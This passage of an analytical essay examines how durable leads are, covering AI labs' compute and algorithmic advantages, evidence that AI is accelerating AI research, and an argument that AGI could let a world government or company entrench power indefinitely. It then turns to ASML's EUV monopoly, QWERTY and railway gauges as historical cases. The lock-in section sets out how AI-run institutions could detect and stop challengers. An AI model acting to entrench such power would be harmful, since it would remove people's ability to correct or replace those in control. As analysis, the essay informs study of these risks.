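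By a rough calculation, such a run is small. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about five weeks. Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, could finish it in three days. A rival with far less compute could do the run if it knew the method.

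Discovering a method takes much more compute than using it, because researchers have to try out many ideas, often in large experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A lead in compute therefore becomes a lead in knowledge, but competitors can sometimes get that knowledge more cheaply than they can get chips.

Small labs may gain little from a new technique even if they learn it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique is as useful as having 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations, but 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25, so a lab limited to small runs would get little benefit from it.

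Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected entry to become easier. Reports at the time suggested that scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, no longer helped much. Caputo reasoned that if labs had to look for progress elsewhere, many more companies could produce frontier models. But pretraining has continued to improve at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as the curves they published in late 2026 show, and even with smaller final training runs, three companies still build the strongest public models.

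### How followers catch up

Ideas spread between labs through publications and through employees who change jobs. In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but OpenAI was the first to commercialise models built on it. Labs have since become more secretive. Vipra and Korinek report that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google stopped releasing AI papers freely and began to wait until the work had become a product. Employees still move between labs, although Vipra and Korinek expected that a lagging lab would have to pay much more to attract people from the leader.

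In Zhang and Zhang's model, secrecy also has a drawback for the leader, because a lab that closes itself off absorbs less of what others discover. Anthropic evidently thinks its secrets are worth protecting anyway. When METR examined the company's research in 2026, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

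A follower can also imitate a model without knowing how its makers built it. In distillation, the follower sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Alpaca, an open model that Vipra and Korinek mention, learned from a closed model's outputs in this way. Distillation saves the follower much of the cost of finding out what good training data looks like, but it requires a model to copy. A leader can make distillation less effective by keeping its best model for internal use. Anthropic had internal models when METR visited, and they could help its researchers before any rival had seen their answers.

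Models also become obsolete quickly. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the best model can complete tasks ten times as long as the best model of a year earlier could. A lab has only months to recover the cost of each model, which favours labs that already have many customers. But a newcomer has to match only the latest generation, because the leader's old models are worth little.

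Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match any given model. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that compute for notable training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods reduced the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year. Improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching models to use tools, added roughly another factor of three. With these trends combined, the capabilities of the best models improved as if training compute were growing more than thirtyfold a year.

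On those figures, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would reach the leader's current level in about eight months. Kaplan says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so the true growth may be slower. If compute grew tenfold a year, the delay would be 12 months. Either way, a large disadvantage in resources causes a fairly short delay, provided the follower learns the leader's methods.

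### What a three-month lag is worth

A lead of a given number of months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. A three-month lag, roughly the distance between the best closed and open-weight models in late 2026, is a 1.8-fold disadvantage if capability doubles every 3.6 months (2^(3/3.6) ≈ 1.8). If capability doubled every month, the same lag would be an eightfold disadvantage.

METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A follower with a 1.8-fold disadvantage would manage about 15 hours, and one with an eightfold disadvantage about three and a half. A customer could use either follower for two-hour jobs, but only the first for a full day's work.

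The eightfold result depends on the lag staying at three months while everything else speeds up. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| What happens when the leader's doubling time falls from 3.6 months to one month | Lag | Gap in capability |
|---|---|---|
| The lag stays the same in months | 3 months | 8-fold |
| The follower speeds up equally, keeping the same ratio of resources and methods | 25 days | 1.8-fold |
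| The follower does not speed up at all (after one year) | 9.5 months | about 720-fold |

The lag stays the same in months if it comes from things AI can't speed up, such as building a data centre, getting an export licence or waiting for a competitor's employee to leave. If the follower only has less compute, its disadvantage is a ratio, so faster progress shortens the delay without widening the gap. The third assumption fits a leader whose own AI speeds up its research while the follower has nothing similar.

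Real followers probably combine the three. A Chinese lab short of chips has a resource disadvantage, which may grow if export controls tighten, but it can copy models within weeks of their release. Predictions that a small lead will soon become overwhelming usually depend on one of the rows in which the gap widens, so they need evidence that followers cannot speed up too.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

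Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much Claude speeds it up. If the work Claude led took no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The speed-up could be larger if Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend much of the time they save on checking Claude's work.

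METR's staff looked at speed more directly, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying data on released and unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. If Anthropic kept that up for a year while a rival continued at the old rate, Anthropic's lead would grow by more than eight months of progress at that rate.

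The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Many of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much research. METR was still confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

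The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and it overtook its rivals. Anthropic's rate doubled similarly in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same change in training methods, made a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes acceleration on three of its four measures to reasoning models. METR itself thought that factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration, so the dispute is mainly about what has happened since.

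The two explanations imply different things about a lead. A training method that spreads from lab to lab lets followers catch up and sometimes pass the leader. AI assistance could widen the lead, but only if the leader's private models help its research more than the models available to rivals help theirs.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that using AI to build AI doesn't automatically speed up progress. In October 2026, the lab reported no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one of its models scored above the trend, the lab credited more compute and organisational investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major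 factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind measured different things, and each has reasons to present its progress in a particular way. METR's study is better evidence than either company's own account, though it covers only one lab and readers cannot check the material that Anthropic removed. It makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but it doesn't show that the company's lead is growing, because nobody has done a comparable study at its rivals.

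Even a real speed-up might not keep growing. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Lifland and colleagues all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It is uncertain whether the acceleration will compound, which requires each round of better algorithms to add enough research ability to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones.

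Davidson accepts that scale-dependent algorithms count against an explosion driven by software alone, since a lab with fixed compute could not do the larger training runs that those algorithms need to be useful. Davidson thinks the effect is small, but bases this on a guess about how AI companies measure algorithmic progress, and asks them to publish data that would settle the question.

A deliberate slowdown would also change who leads. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs set common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Followers could close the gap while a leader waited to cross a limit.

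### From temporary power to lasting power

A lead of a few years would matter for much longer if its holder could use it to gain another. William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote Forethought's essay on path dependence, calls this possibility "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government forms and its leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to find a way to secure another 20, and the 20 to secure another 40, without ever needing a plan for holding power indefinitely.

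The argument depends on the chance of success at each step. Three steps cover 70 years and six cover 630. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the leaders have a 73% chance of lasting 70 years and a 53% chance of lasting 630. At 70% per step, they have only a 34% chance of lasting even 70 years. Leaders who instead ran a constant 10% risk of losing power in every decade would have a 48% chance of lasting 70 years and almost none of lasting 630. MacAskill must therefore assume that power reliably brings longer and longer periods of security.

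He bases this largely on *AGI and Lock-in*, in which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make very stable institutions feasible. An institution could store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, so that they would not fade as human memories and traditions do. AI systems could do all the work its survival depends on. If their goals drifted as they learned, the institution could compare them with freshly restarted copies of the originals. If it had military and economic dominance, it could also detect and stop challengers.

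The institution would not need all of this from the start. Its founders could first secure a few decades of stability, use that time to develop better technology, and decide later exactly what to preserve.

The argument requires AGI and a reliable way of giving it chosen goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way of doing this. For stability over millions of years, they also assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would want to build one whose goals they could not later change.

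Sceptics can reply that history has always been in flux and that every attempt to hold power indefinitely has failed. MacAskill answers that past flux does not guarantee future flux, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues identify four causes of past instability that AGI could remove: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, ended after 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no other countries to defeat it.

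Evidence is mixed on whether removing these causes would be enough. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, also cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer without ageing, so most evidently lose power for other reasons.

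In MacAskill's roulette analogy, friction stops the wheel. His equivalents of friction, such as immortality, a single dominant power and the exhaustion of new inventions, don't exist yet, and until they do, AI is likely to make change faster. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AGI could compress a great deal of political upheaval into a single year. They see this as a reason for leaders to invest in stability early, but it is equally a reason to expect early attempts at stability to fail.

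Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that people react to what they see coming. He criticizes two scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control because they include feedback that reinforces this trend but leave out the opposition, conflict and changes of opinion that could halt or reverse it. The criticism also applies to lock-in escape velocity, since each successful step gives outsiders more reason to resist the next. MacAskill would reply that a sufficiently dominant government could suppress this resistance, which makes initial dominance the crucial assumption.

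He expects dominance to come from an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes capability grow faster than exponentially. Even a small lead by one country or coalition could then quickly become decisive. In the lag example, this is true if the followers' delay in months stays the same or grows, but not if the followers speed up too.

Making a lead last would be harder for a company than for a government. A lab that was a few years ahead could sign long contracts for chips and electricity, or persuade officials to exclude its competitors. To stay ahead for the following 20 years, it would also have to keep out new entrants, prevent imitation and avoid being broken up or taken over by the state, and it would probably need a government's help.

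## The EUV lithography consortium, 1997 to 2019

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines may be an example of a government helping to create a lasting lead without intending to. Between 1996 and 1999, the US government stopped paying for research on EUV lithography, Intel paid for it instead, and US officials let ASML use the results but kept out the two Japanese companies that dominated the market. ASML was a minor toolmaker at the time, and no product containing an EUV-printed chip went on sale until 2019. Writers disagree about how much those decisions contributed to its monopoly.

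### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine projects the image of a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Chipmakers repeat this dozens of times to build up a chip. It is hard to print details much smaller than the wavelength of the light. The best machines before EUV use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about one fourteenth as long.

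Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin every second, twice each, which turns them into a glowing plasma. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, so only about 1.4% is left after a dozen reflections, according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile of the Japanese researcher who pioneered the technique. With a weak light source, the machine prints too few wafers to pay for itself, and making the source strong enough was the last big problem that engineers solved.

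DUV machines can also print advanced chips, but they need more exposures. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) reports ASML's estimate that a chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. Each extra step takes time and adds a chance of defects. Chinese chipmakers have to use DUV because the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them EUV machines.

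### Intel pays for the research

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, who worked for the Japanese telephone company NTT, showed that mirrors could focus light of these wavelengths into an image. The audience was sceptical when he presented the result to the Japan Society of Applied Physics. That year Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government, and reviewers replied that the industry would never need to print features as small as 0.1 micron on silicon chips. Even so, three Department of Energy laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley) went on to develop the technique, partly through their nuclear weapons work.

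The department stopped funding the programme around the start of 1996, as part of wider budget cuts. Intel, then the leading maker of processors, supplied bridge money to keep the researchers together. According to SPIE's profile, Intel's research director, John Carruthers, had concluded that the company needed to bet a billion dollars on an industry-wide EUV project. Andy Grove, who ran Intel, pounded the table in anger, but co-founder Gordon Moore saw no alternative, and Grove went along.

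In 1997 Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a consortium called EUV LLC. It committed $250 million over three years, with $130 million for the laboratories' expenses and $120 million in materials, equipment and staff, according to the transcript of Intel's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997). In return, the members got exclusive use of the laboratories' inventions within EUV lithography. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that other American companies could join for at least $5 million.

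Moore told reporters that the programme "would otherwise have fallen off the laboratory's plate". EUV research would have continued without it, because Japan and Europe set up their own government-funded consortia in 1998, but the largest group of experts might have broken up. Kinoshita later listed about 300 people who had made important contributions by 1996, and VerWey counts about 225 of them in the United States.

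Intel's decision can reasonably be called an early contingency, since its managers disagreed and the government had just withdrawn. EUV also looked unlikely to succeed. In 1997, a task force convened by SEMATECH, a consortium set up to support the American chip industry, ranked it fourth among the possible successors to DUV, behind techniques using X-rays, electrons and ions. Moore called EUV "one additional alternative" and hoped that other companies would keep working on their own alternatives.

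### Washington keeps out Nikon and Canon

The chipmakers in EUV LLC needed a toolmaker to build the EUV machines they wanted to buy. Two Japanese companies were the obvious candidates. Nikon had 50% of the world market for lithography machines and Canon had 29%, according to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a Congressional Research Service report. ASML had 10%, and all the American toolmakers together had less than 10%.

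In the autumn of 1997 Intel announced that it would bring in both Nikon and ASML, according to AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997). Moore expected the participating toolmakers to include companies that supplied more than 75% of the industry's machines. That would have required Nikon, because all the other toolmakers together supplied only half, on Schacht and McLoughlin's figures. The Energy Department's original terms let any company have a licence on an equal basis, but foreign companies would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years.

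Opposition began immediately. The first question at the launch came from a reporter for *Nature*, who asked how the government would avoid perpetuating Japanese dominance. Art Zafiropoulo, who ran the American toolmaker Ultratech Stepper, warned that giving the work to foreign companies would eventually destroy the country's lithography business. Four senior Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the energy secretary 23 questions and objected to giving either Nikon or ASML access to laboratories that worked on national defence. The Commerce Department held a forum on creating another consortium of American companies. According to a department press release, William Reinsch, one of its under secretaries, said that the new technology could help the country "regain leadership in international markets".

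Schacht and McLoughlin noted that the law did not forbid foreign participation. When they wrote in January 1998, the consortium was still negotiating a licence with Nikon. By July, Physics Today (1998) reported that Nikon and Canon were out, and that Intel had licensed the technology to one small American toolmaker, Silicon Valley Group (SVG), and would also license it to Ultratech. ASML stayed in, and few people worried about it because it had only 10% of the market.

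There is strong evidence that the decision to exclude Nikon could have gone the other way. The paying members wanted Nikon, the original terms allowed it, and the talks lasted for months. Informed observers did not foresee the result either. In *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question*, a 1997 trade commentary, Dunn predicted some opposition from Congress and the Pentagon but thought the chipmakers would get their way, probably by choosing a Japanese or Dutch company. On the other hand, American politicians had worried about Japanese chip companies for a decade, so a different group of officials might well have reached the same decision. The choice of ASML looks more accidental, since Washington accepted the company partly because it was too small to seem a threat.

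### ASML's terms

Intel pushed for ASML to join because it wanted faster progress. Hacker, in *How ASML took over the world*, adds that the members feared depending on SVG, which had about 5% of the market. Some US officials objected that a foreign company might end up with inventions that American taxpayers had paid for. ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory comparable in size to its Dutch one, buy 55% of the components for its EUV machines from US suppliers, and share what it learned from Europe's EUV research.

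VerWey writes that the 55% promise guaranteed enough American content to bring the machines under US export controls, but Hacker says that the US government never enforced it and that 80% of ASML's spending now goes to suppliers in Europe and the Middle East. The government's influence over ASML's exports may come less from the promise than from the company's later purchase of Cymer, the San Diego firm that developed the machines' light source.

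ASML was not yet very confident in EUV when it joined EUV LLC. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* (1999) noted that the company was also working on electron-beam and ion-beam machines. In early 2001 ASML closed its electron-beam joint venture with the American company Applied Materials, citing EUV's potential to serve several generations of chips. VerWey thinks ASML's membership increased enthusiasm for EUV at the expense of the alternatives.

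ASML then bought one of its American competitors, Silicon Valley Group (SVG). It made the offer in 2000, and the deal closed in 2001 after a US national security review. The main condition, according to ASML's *ASM Lithography and Silicon Valley Group receive CFIUS approval* (2001), was that ASML try to sell SVG's mirror-polishing subsidiary, Tinsley Laboratories, or else run it under restrictions. The purchase made ASML the world's largest lithography company and brought it closer to Intel, a longtime SVG customer that had lobbied for the deal because it doubted that SVG could deliver an EUV machine.

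The merger has received less attention than the exclusion of the Japanese companies, but it may have mattered as much. It removed the most promising American competitor and, with Nikon and Canon already shut out, left ASML as the only established toolmaker in the consortium with a realistic chance of building an EUV machine.

### From prototype to product

In April 2001 the consortium unveiled the first full-scale prototype. Chuck Gwyn, its programme manager, said in Intel's *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001) that it proved EUV lithography worked. EUV LLC had hoped for a factory-ready machine in 2004 but ended that year without one. Engineers had meanwhile found ways to keep improving DUV, which made EUV less urgent. In 2005 a speaker at an industry conference predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

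Nikon and Canon competed to develop EUV lithography for most of this period. Japan's first consortium, ASET, started a nine-year EUV programme in 1998 with ten chipmakers and two equipment suppliers, and reported its own prototype in 2002. That year Nikon, Canon and other Japanese companies, supported by the trade ministry, formed another group, EUVA, to develop light sources, optics and complete machines. The consortia in Japan, Europe and the United States shared results at an annual workshop.

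| | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the lithography market, about 1997 | 10% | 50% | 29% |
| Alternative to EUV it also backed | Electron beams, until 2001 | Electron beams, until 2005 | X-rays, until 2001 |
| Consortia for EUV | Europe's EUCLIDES from 1998, EUV LLC from 1999 | EUVA from 2002 | EUVA from 2002 |
| Gave up on EUV | Never | 2011 | By 2009 |

ASML shipped its first two EUV prototypes in 2006, to research centres in Belgium and New York State. In 2007 Nikon reported that its first two would go to Intel and to Selete, a Japanese joint venture. By this measure, Nikon was only about a year behind in 2007, eight years after ASML had joined the American consortium, although the two companies' machines may not have been equally good.

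The gap widened when the companies tried to turn prototypes into products. In 2001 the industry expected an EUV machine to cost $15 million to $20 million. The pre-production model that ASML delivered to Samsung in 2010 cost $120 million. Canon had already given up by then, and Nikon followed in 2011.

ASML was also short of cash. In 2012 it sold a 23% stake to its three largest customers, who also agreed to fund its research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer for $2.5 billion, and engineers from ASML and TSMC worked together until a machine could print 500 wafers a day for a month. The first products containing EUV-printed chips appeared in 2019. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), an account published by ASML, quotes Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme in 1997, admitting that this was 13 years later than he had predicted.

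Intel paid for much of the early EUV research, but TSMC and Samsung were the first to mass-produce chips with the technology. Intel struggled with its own manufacturing and began using EUV machines in volume only in 2023.

### Did the exclusion create the monopoly?

VerWey quotes a retrospective by the former head of EUV LLC, who wrote that failing to recognise early on that Washington would block Japanese licensees "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment" for EUV. VerWey cites a 2008 handbook for the passage. If it dates from then, its author was worried about the lack of competition at least three years before Nikon gave up, and was not just explaining a monopoly that already existed.

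The statement is a criticism of the consortium's planning as well as the government's decision. If the members had known in 1997 that they could not license Nikon, they would have had a strong reason to build up another supplier that the government would accept. Instead, Intel encouraged ASML to buy the leading American candidate.

Hacker argues that if ASML had not joined the programme, Canon and Nikon would probably still dominate a less advanced lithography industry. Hacker's own account of the 2000s makes this hard to believe, because ASML overtook its competitors with DUV machines. One of its designs measured one wafer while printing another, so the light source spent less time idle. ASML also adopted immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer so that 193-nanometre light can print finer patterns. Nikon tried to move to a 157-nanometre light source, which required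 lenses made of a brittle crystal, and abandoned the project in 2005. Hacker puts ASML's market share at 53% that year and at two thirds by 2010. VerWey describes ASML and Nikon as still competing head to head in the mid-2000s, so it is unclear exactly when ASML won, but it was before anyone could sell a chip made with EUV.

A licence would not have kept Nikon out of the 157-nanometre project or given it ASML's faster machines, but it might have influenced Nikon's other big bet, on electron beams. ASML gave up on electron beams less than two years after joining EUV LLC, while Nikon, outside the consortium, continued for another four years. Membership may have persuaded ASML that EUV was the safer choice. But Nikon had its own reasons for preferring electron beams, and the EUV research was widely available. Schacht and McLoughlin had noted in January 1998, before the exclusion was final, that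 neither Nikon nor Canon was considered a leader in EUV.

In 2003 Intel tried to undo some of the damage by buying $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to get Nikon to commit fully to EUV. The theory of market correction predicts this, since a large customer had good reason to pay for a second supplier. But nine years later Intel committed $4 billion to ASML, more than 40 times as much. Intel cared most about getting a working machine quickly, and VerWey concludes that Intel's support was the main reason for ASML's monopoly.

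That support came partly from the events of the 1990s. ASML met the consortium's researchers, worked with Intel and bought Intel's supplier while its Japanese rivals were shut out. But ASML had started work on EUV in 1997, two years before it joined EUV LLC, and its long-standing German partner Zeiss supplied the crucial mirrors. If Washington had excluded ASML too, the company would probably still have developed EUV, but more slowly and with a weaker case for funding from Intel.

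The cost of EUV better explains why only one company was left. Hacker cites estimates that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on it by 2014, so the consortium's original $250 million was about 1% of the total. Few customers buy the machines, and in 2022 ASML was trying to raise production from 40 to about 60 a year. A development budget of $1 billion a year would add about $17 million to the cost of each of 60 machines, or $33 million if two companies each spent that much and split the orders equally. ASML's total research budget passed $1 billion in 2015. A second supplier would have had to cover these costs for years before selling anything, and customers would have had to pay most of them.

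Early events therefore probably had more influence on which company won than on how many did, and even that influence was only partial. ASML's success with DUV machines gave it the money and customers to carry on when Canon and Nikon stopped, and the exclusion gave it a head start and fewer competitors for Intel's backing. Nobody can tell how Nikon would have done with a licence.

Liebowitz and Margolis would call the monopoly a remediable inefficiency only if a second supplier had been worth its cost. The three chipmakers evidently thought in 2012 that it was not, since they paid to finish one EUV programme instead of reviving another. They did not take into account the interests of future chip designers, AI labs or governments, which now have to deal with a single supplier in a single country. American politicians had tried to protect the American lithography industry from Japan, but a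 Dutch competitor ended up with it.

### How long the monopoly could last

EUV LLC closed in 2004 but ASML still has a monopoly, so at least some effect of the 1990s may have outlasted its cause. The members' exclusive rights to the laboratories' inventions could have lasted longer than the consortium, but they would not explain why nobody has entered the market since 2011, so other things now keep competitors out.

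One is know-how. ASML buys most of its parts from about 5,000 suppliers, owns nearly a quarter of Zeiss's optics business, and works so closely with the laser maker Trumpf that a Trumpf executive described the two as virtually merged. An ASML engineer, who had an interest in saying so, once told the founder of a Chinese rival that he could not reproduce the machines even with the blueprints. Chinese companies have hired former ASML engineers, but Hacker finds no sign that this has narrowed the gap.

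Chipmakers have also adapted their masks, chemicals and design software to EUV, a case of the technical interrelatedness that David described. A rival to ASML would have to build a machine that works with all of these or persuade customers to change them. ASML's engineers also learn things from each machine in use that a newcomer would have to learn elsewhere.

Governments have sometimes helped the incumbent as well. Mapper, a Dutch company that developed electron-beam machines for making chips, went bankrupt. According to Bits&Chips, the Pentagon then pressed the Dutch government to intervene over Mapper's patents because the company had approached potential investors from China. The government turned to ASML, which outbid the other buyers. American officials wanted to keep the technology away from China, but the sale also gave the dominant toolmaker the patents of a failed challenger.

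ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to products on sale. At that pace, a challenger with a comparable prototype today would not sell to mass producers until about 2039. It could be faster, because it would know that EUV works and could hire experienced people, and because ASML was under less pressure while DUV kept improving. But it would have to compete with an established product, which ASML did not. In the 2026 opinion piece *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?*, Rogan expects ASML to remain extraordinarily powerful well into the next decade, even if a promising laboratory technology emerges.

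The best-known new American effort is xLight, a startup with US government funding that is developing a more powerful light source for EUV machines. If it succeeds, ASML's machines will print more wafers, but chipmakers will still need to buy the machines from ASML. xLight might gain some bargaining power over ASML as the supplier of an important component.

Earlier leaders in lithography did not keep their lead for long. According to an account published by SemiWiki, the American company Cobilt lost its lead when Perkin-Elmer introduced machines that projected the pattern onto the wafer, which Cobilt tried and failed to build itself. Another American company, GCA, later led the world until Nikon and Canon overtook it in the 1980s. Nikon and Canon still had 79% of the market in about 1997 but have around 10% now. Nikon fell behind ASML after choosing the wrong successor to 193-nanometre light.

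ASML could lose its position in the same way if a different technique overtakes EUV, or if a government funds a rival for a decade or more without expecting a profit. China has the strongest reason to do so, because its companies cannot buy ASML's best machines. Its chipmakers have also become a large captive market for any domestic machine that works, even one slower and less reliable than ASML's.

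## Other historical cases: standards, reactors and closed clubs

ASML's monopoly is still in place, so nobody knows how it will end, but older cases have had more time to play out. Economists have argued about path dependence mainly through four technical examples: a keyboard, a railway gauge, a video cassette and a nuclear reactor. In other cases, governments decided who could belong to a club.

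### The QWERTY keyboard

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and his backer James Densmore started with an alphabetical keyboard and arrived at a layout close to QWERTY in 1872. Each key swung a metal typebar up to the paper, and neighbouring typebars jammed if a typist struck their keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 but was struggling to sell the machine five years later. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam and used a more sensible layout called Ideal. Its middle row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

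David attributes QWERTY's victory to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Teachers first taught it on Remington's layout, so offices bought QWERTY machines to suit trained typists, and more typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the claim that QWERTY's dominance was a bad result. David had relied on a 1944 US Navy study, which reported that typists who retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. The Library of Congress (2023) still gives the study's figure of about a 74% rise in output. Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down a copy of the study and listed its faults in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words a minute, while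 18 who took more QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the Navy used the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group, and averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid much of that group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

Better evidence suggests that Dvorak is only slightly faster than QWERTY. A US government test of 20 typists in 1956 found no case for switching. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and the design expert Donald Norman gave Puffert an estimate of about 10%. Retraining took the Navy's typists 83 hours. Someone who gained 5% would have to type for about 1,660 hours to recover that time, which is most of a working year for a full-time typist and about four and a half years for someone who types an hour a day.

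But Kay (2011) pointed out in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that even a product only 2.3% better than its rival should normally gain customers unless something blocks it. Beginners have nothing to unlearn, so for them the obstacle must be the machines and typists already around them. Puffert adds that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing schools. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered training themselves, but gave no evidence that the makers did so when it mattered.

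In 2011 Kay thought his evidence strongly supported David and Arthur, but by 2013 he was arguing that QWERTY would win again if history were rerun. He counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars follow one another in real text. Kay's *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* reports 158 such pairs in the whole of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* for an 1896 Remington, compared with 9,649 for an alphabetical keyboard and 5,099 for Dvorak's. Sholes had put letters that rarely follow one another in English on neighbouring typebars. The French, German and Italian versions move a few letters to suit their own languages.

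This shows that QWERTY was excellent at preventing jams. It is little evidence about Dvorak's layout, which dates from the 1930s and was never meant for those machines. The rerun argument is also too strong, because Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, accept that other arrangements, such as one with V and J exchanged, might have prevented jams as well. They quote an 1872 letter in which Densmore wrote that the new layout "makes but little or no difference" to the typist. The partners were still discussing changes in 1877. A rerun might therefore produce a different keyboard that seldom jammed, and Remington would again have to survive the 1870s.

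Remington stopped making that kind of typewriter in 1915. Typebars on later typewriters could still collide, but computer keys cannot. QWERTY has outlasted the problem it solved, even though any computer can switch layouts with a change of settings. Galbraith and Kay suggest that it also survives because it makes typists alternate hands often, which is faster. If they are right, the historical accident did even less harm than the ergonomic studies imply.

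### Railway gauge

Railways could easily have adopted a different gauge. George Stephenson's main rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the model for many early lines, planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Some American engineers who visited Stephenson's railway copied its gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but others remembered only that the rails should be about five feet apart. According to *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, the promoters of one Ohio railway bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order because they liked its whistle. They built their track to fit it, which brought a gauge of 4 feet 10 inches to Ohio.

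New lines almost always copied a neighbour's gauge. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, simulated this with a version of Arthur's model in which each railway's choice depends on the lines next to it rather than the whole market. The simulated continent divides into regions with different gauges, and small changes in the order of construction alter the map of gauges. North America also divided, into nine gauge regions by the 1860s. From an average starting point, a train could reach only 18% of the continent's network without meeting a different gauge.

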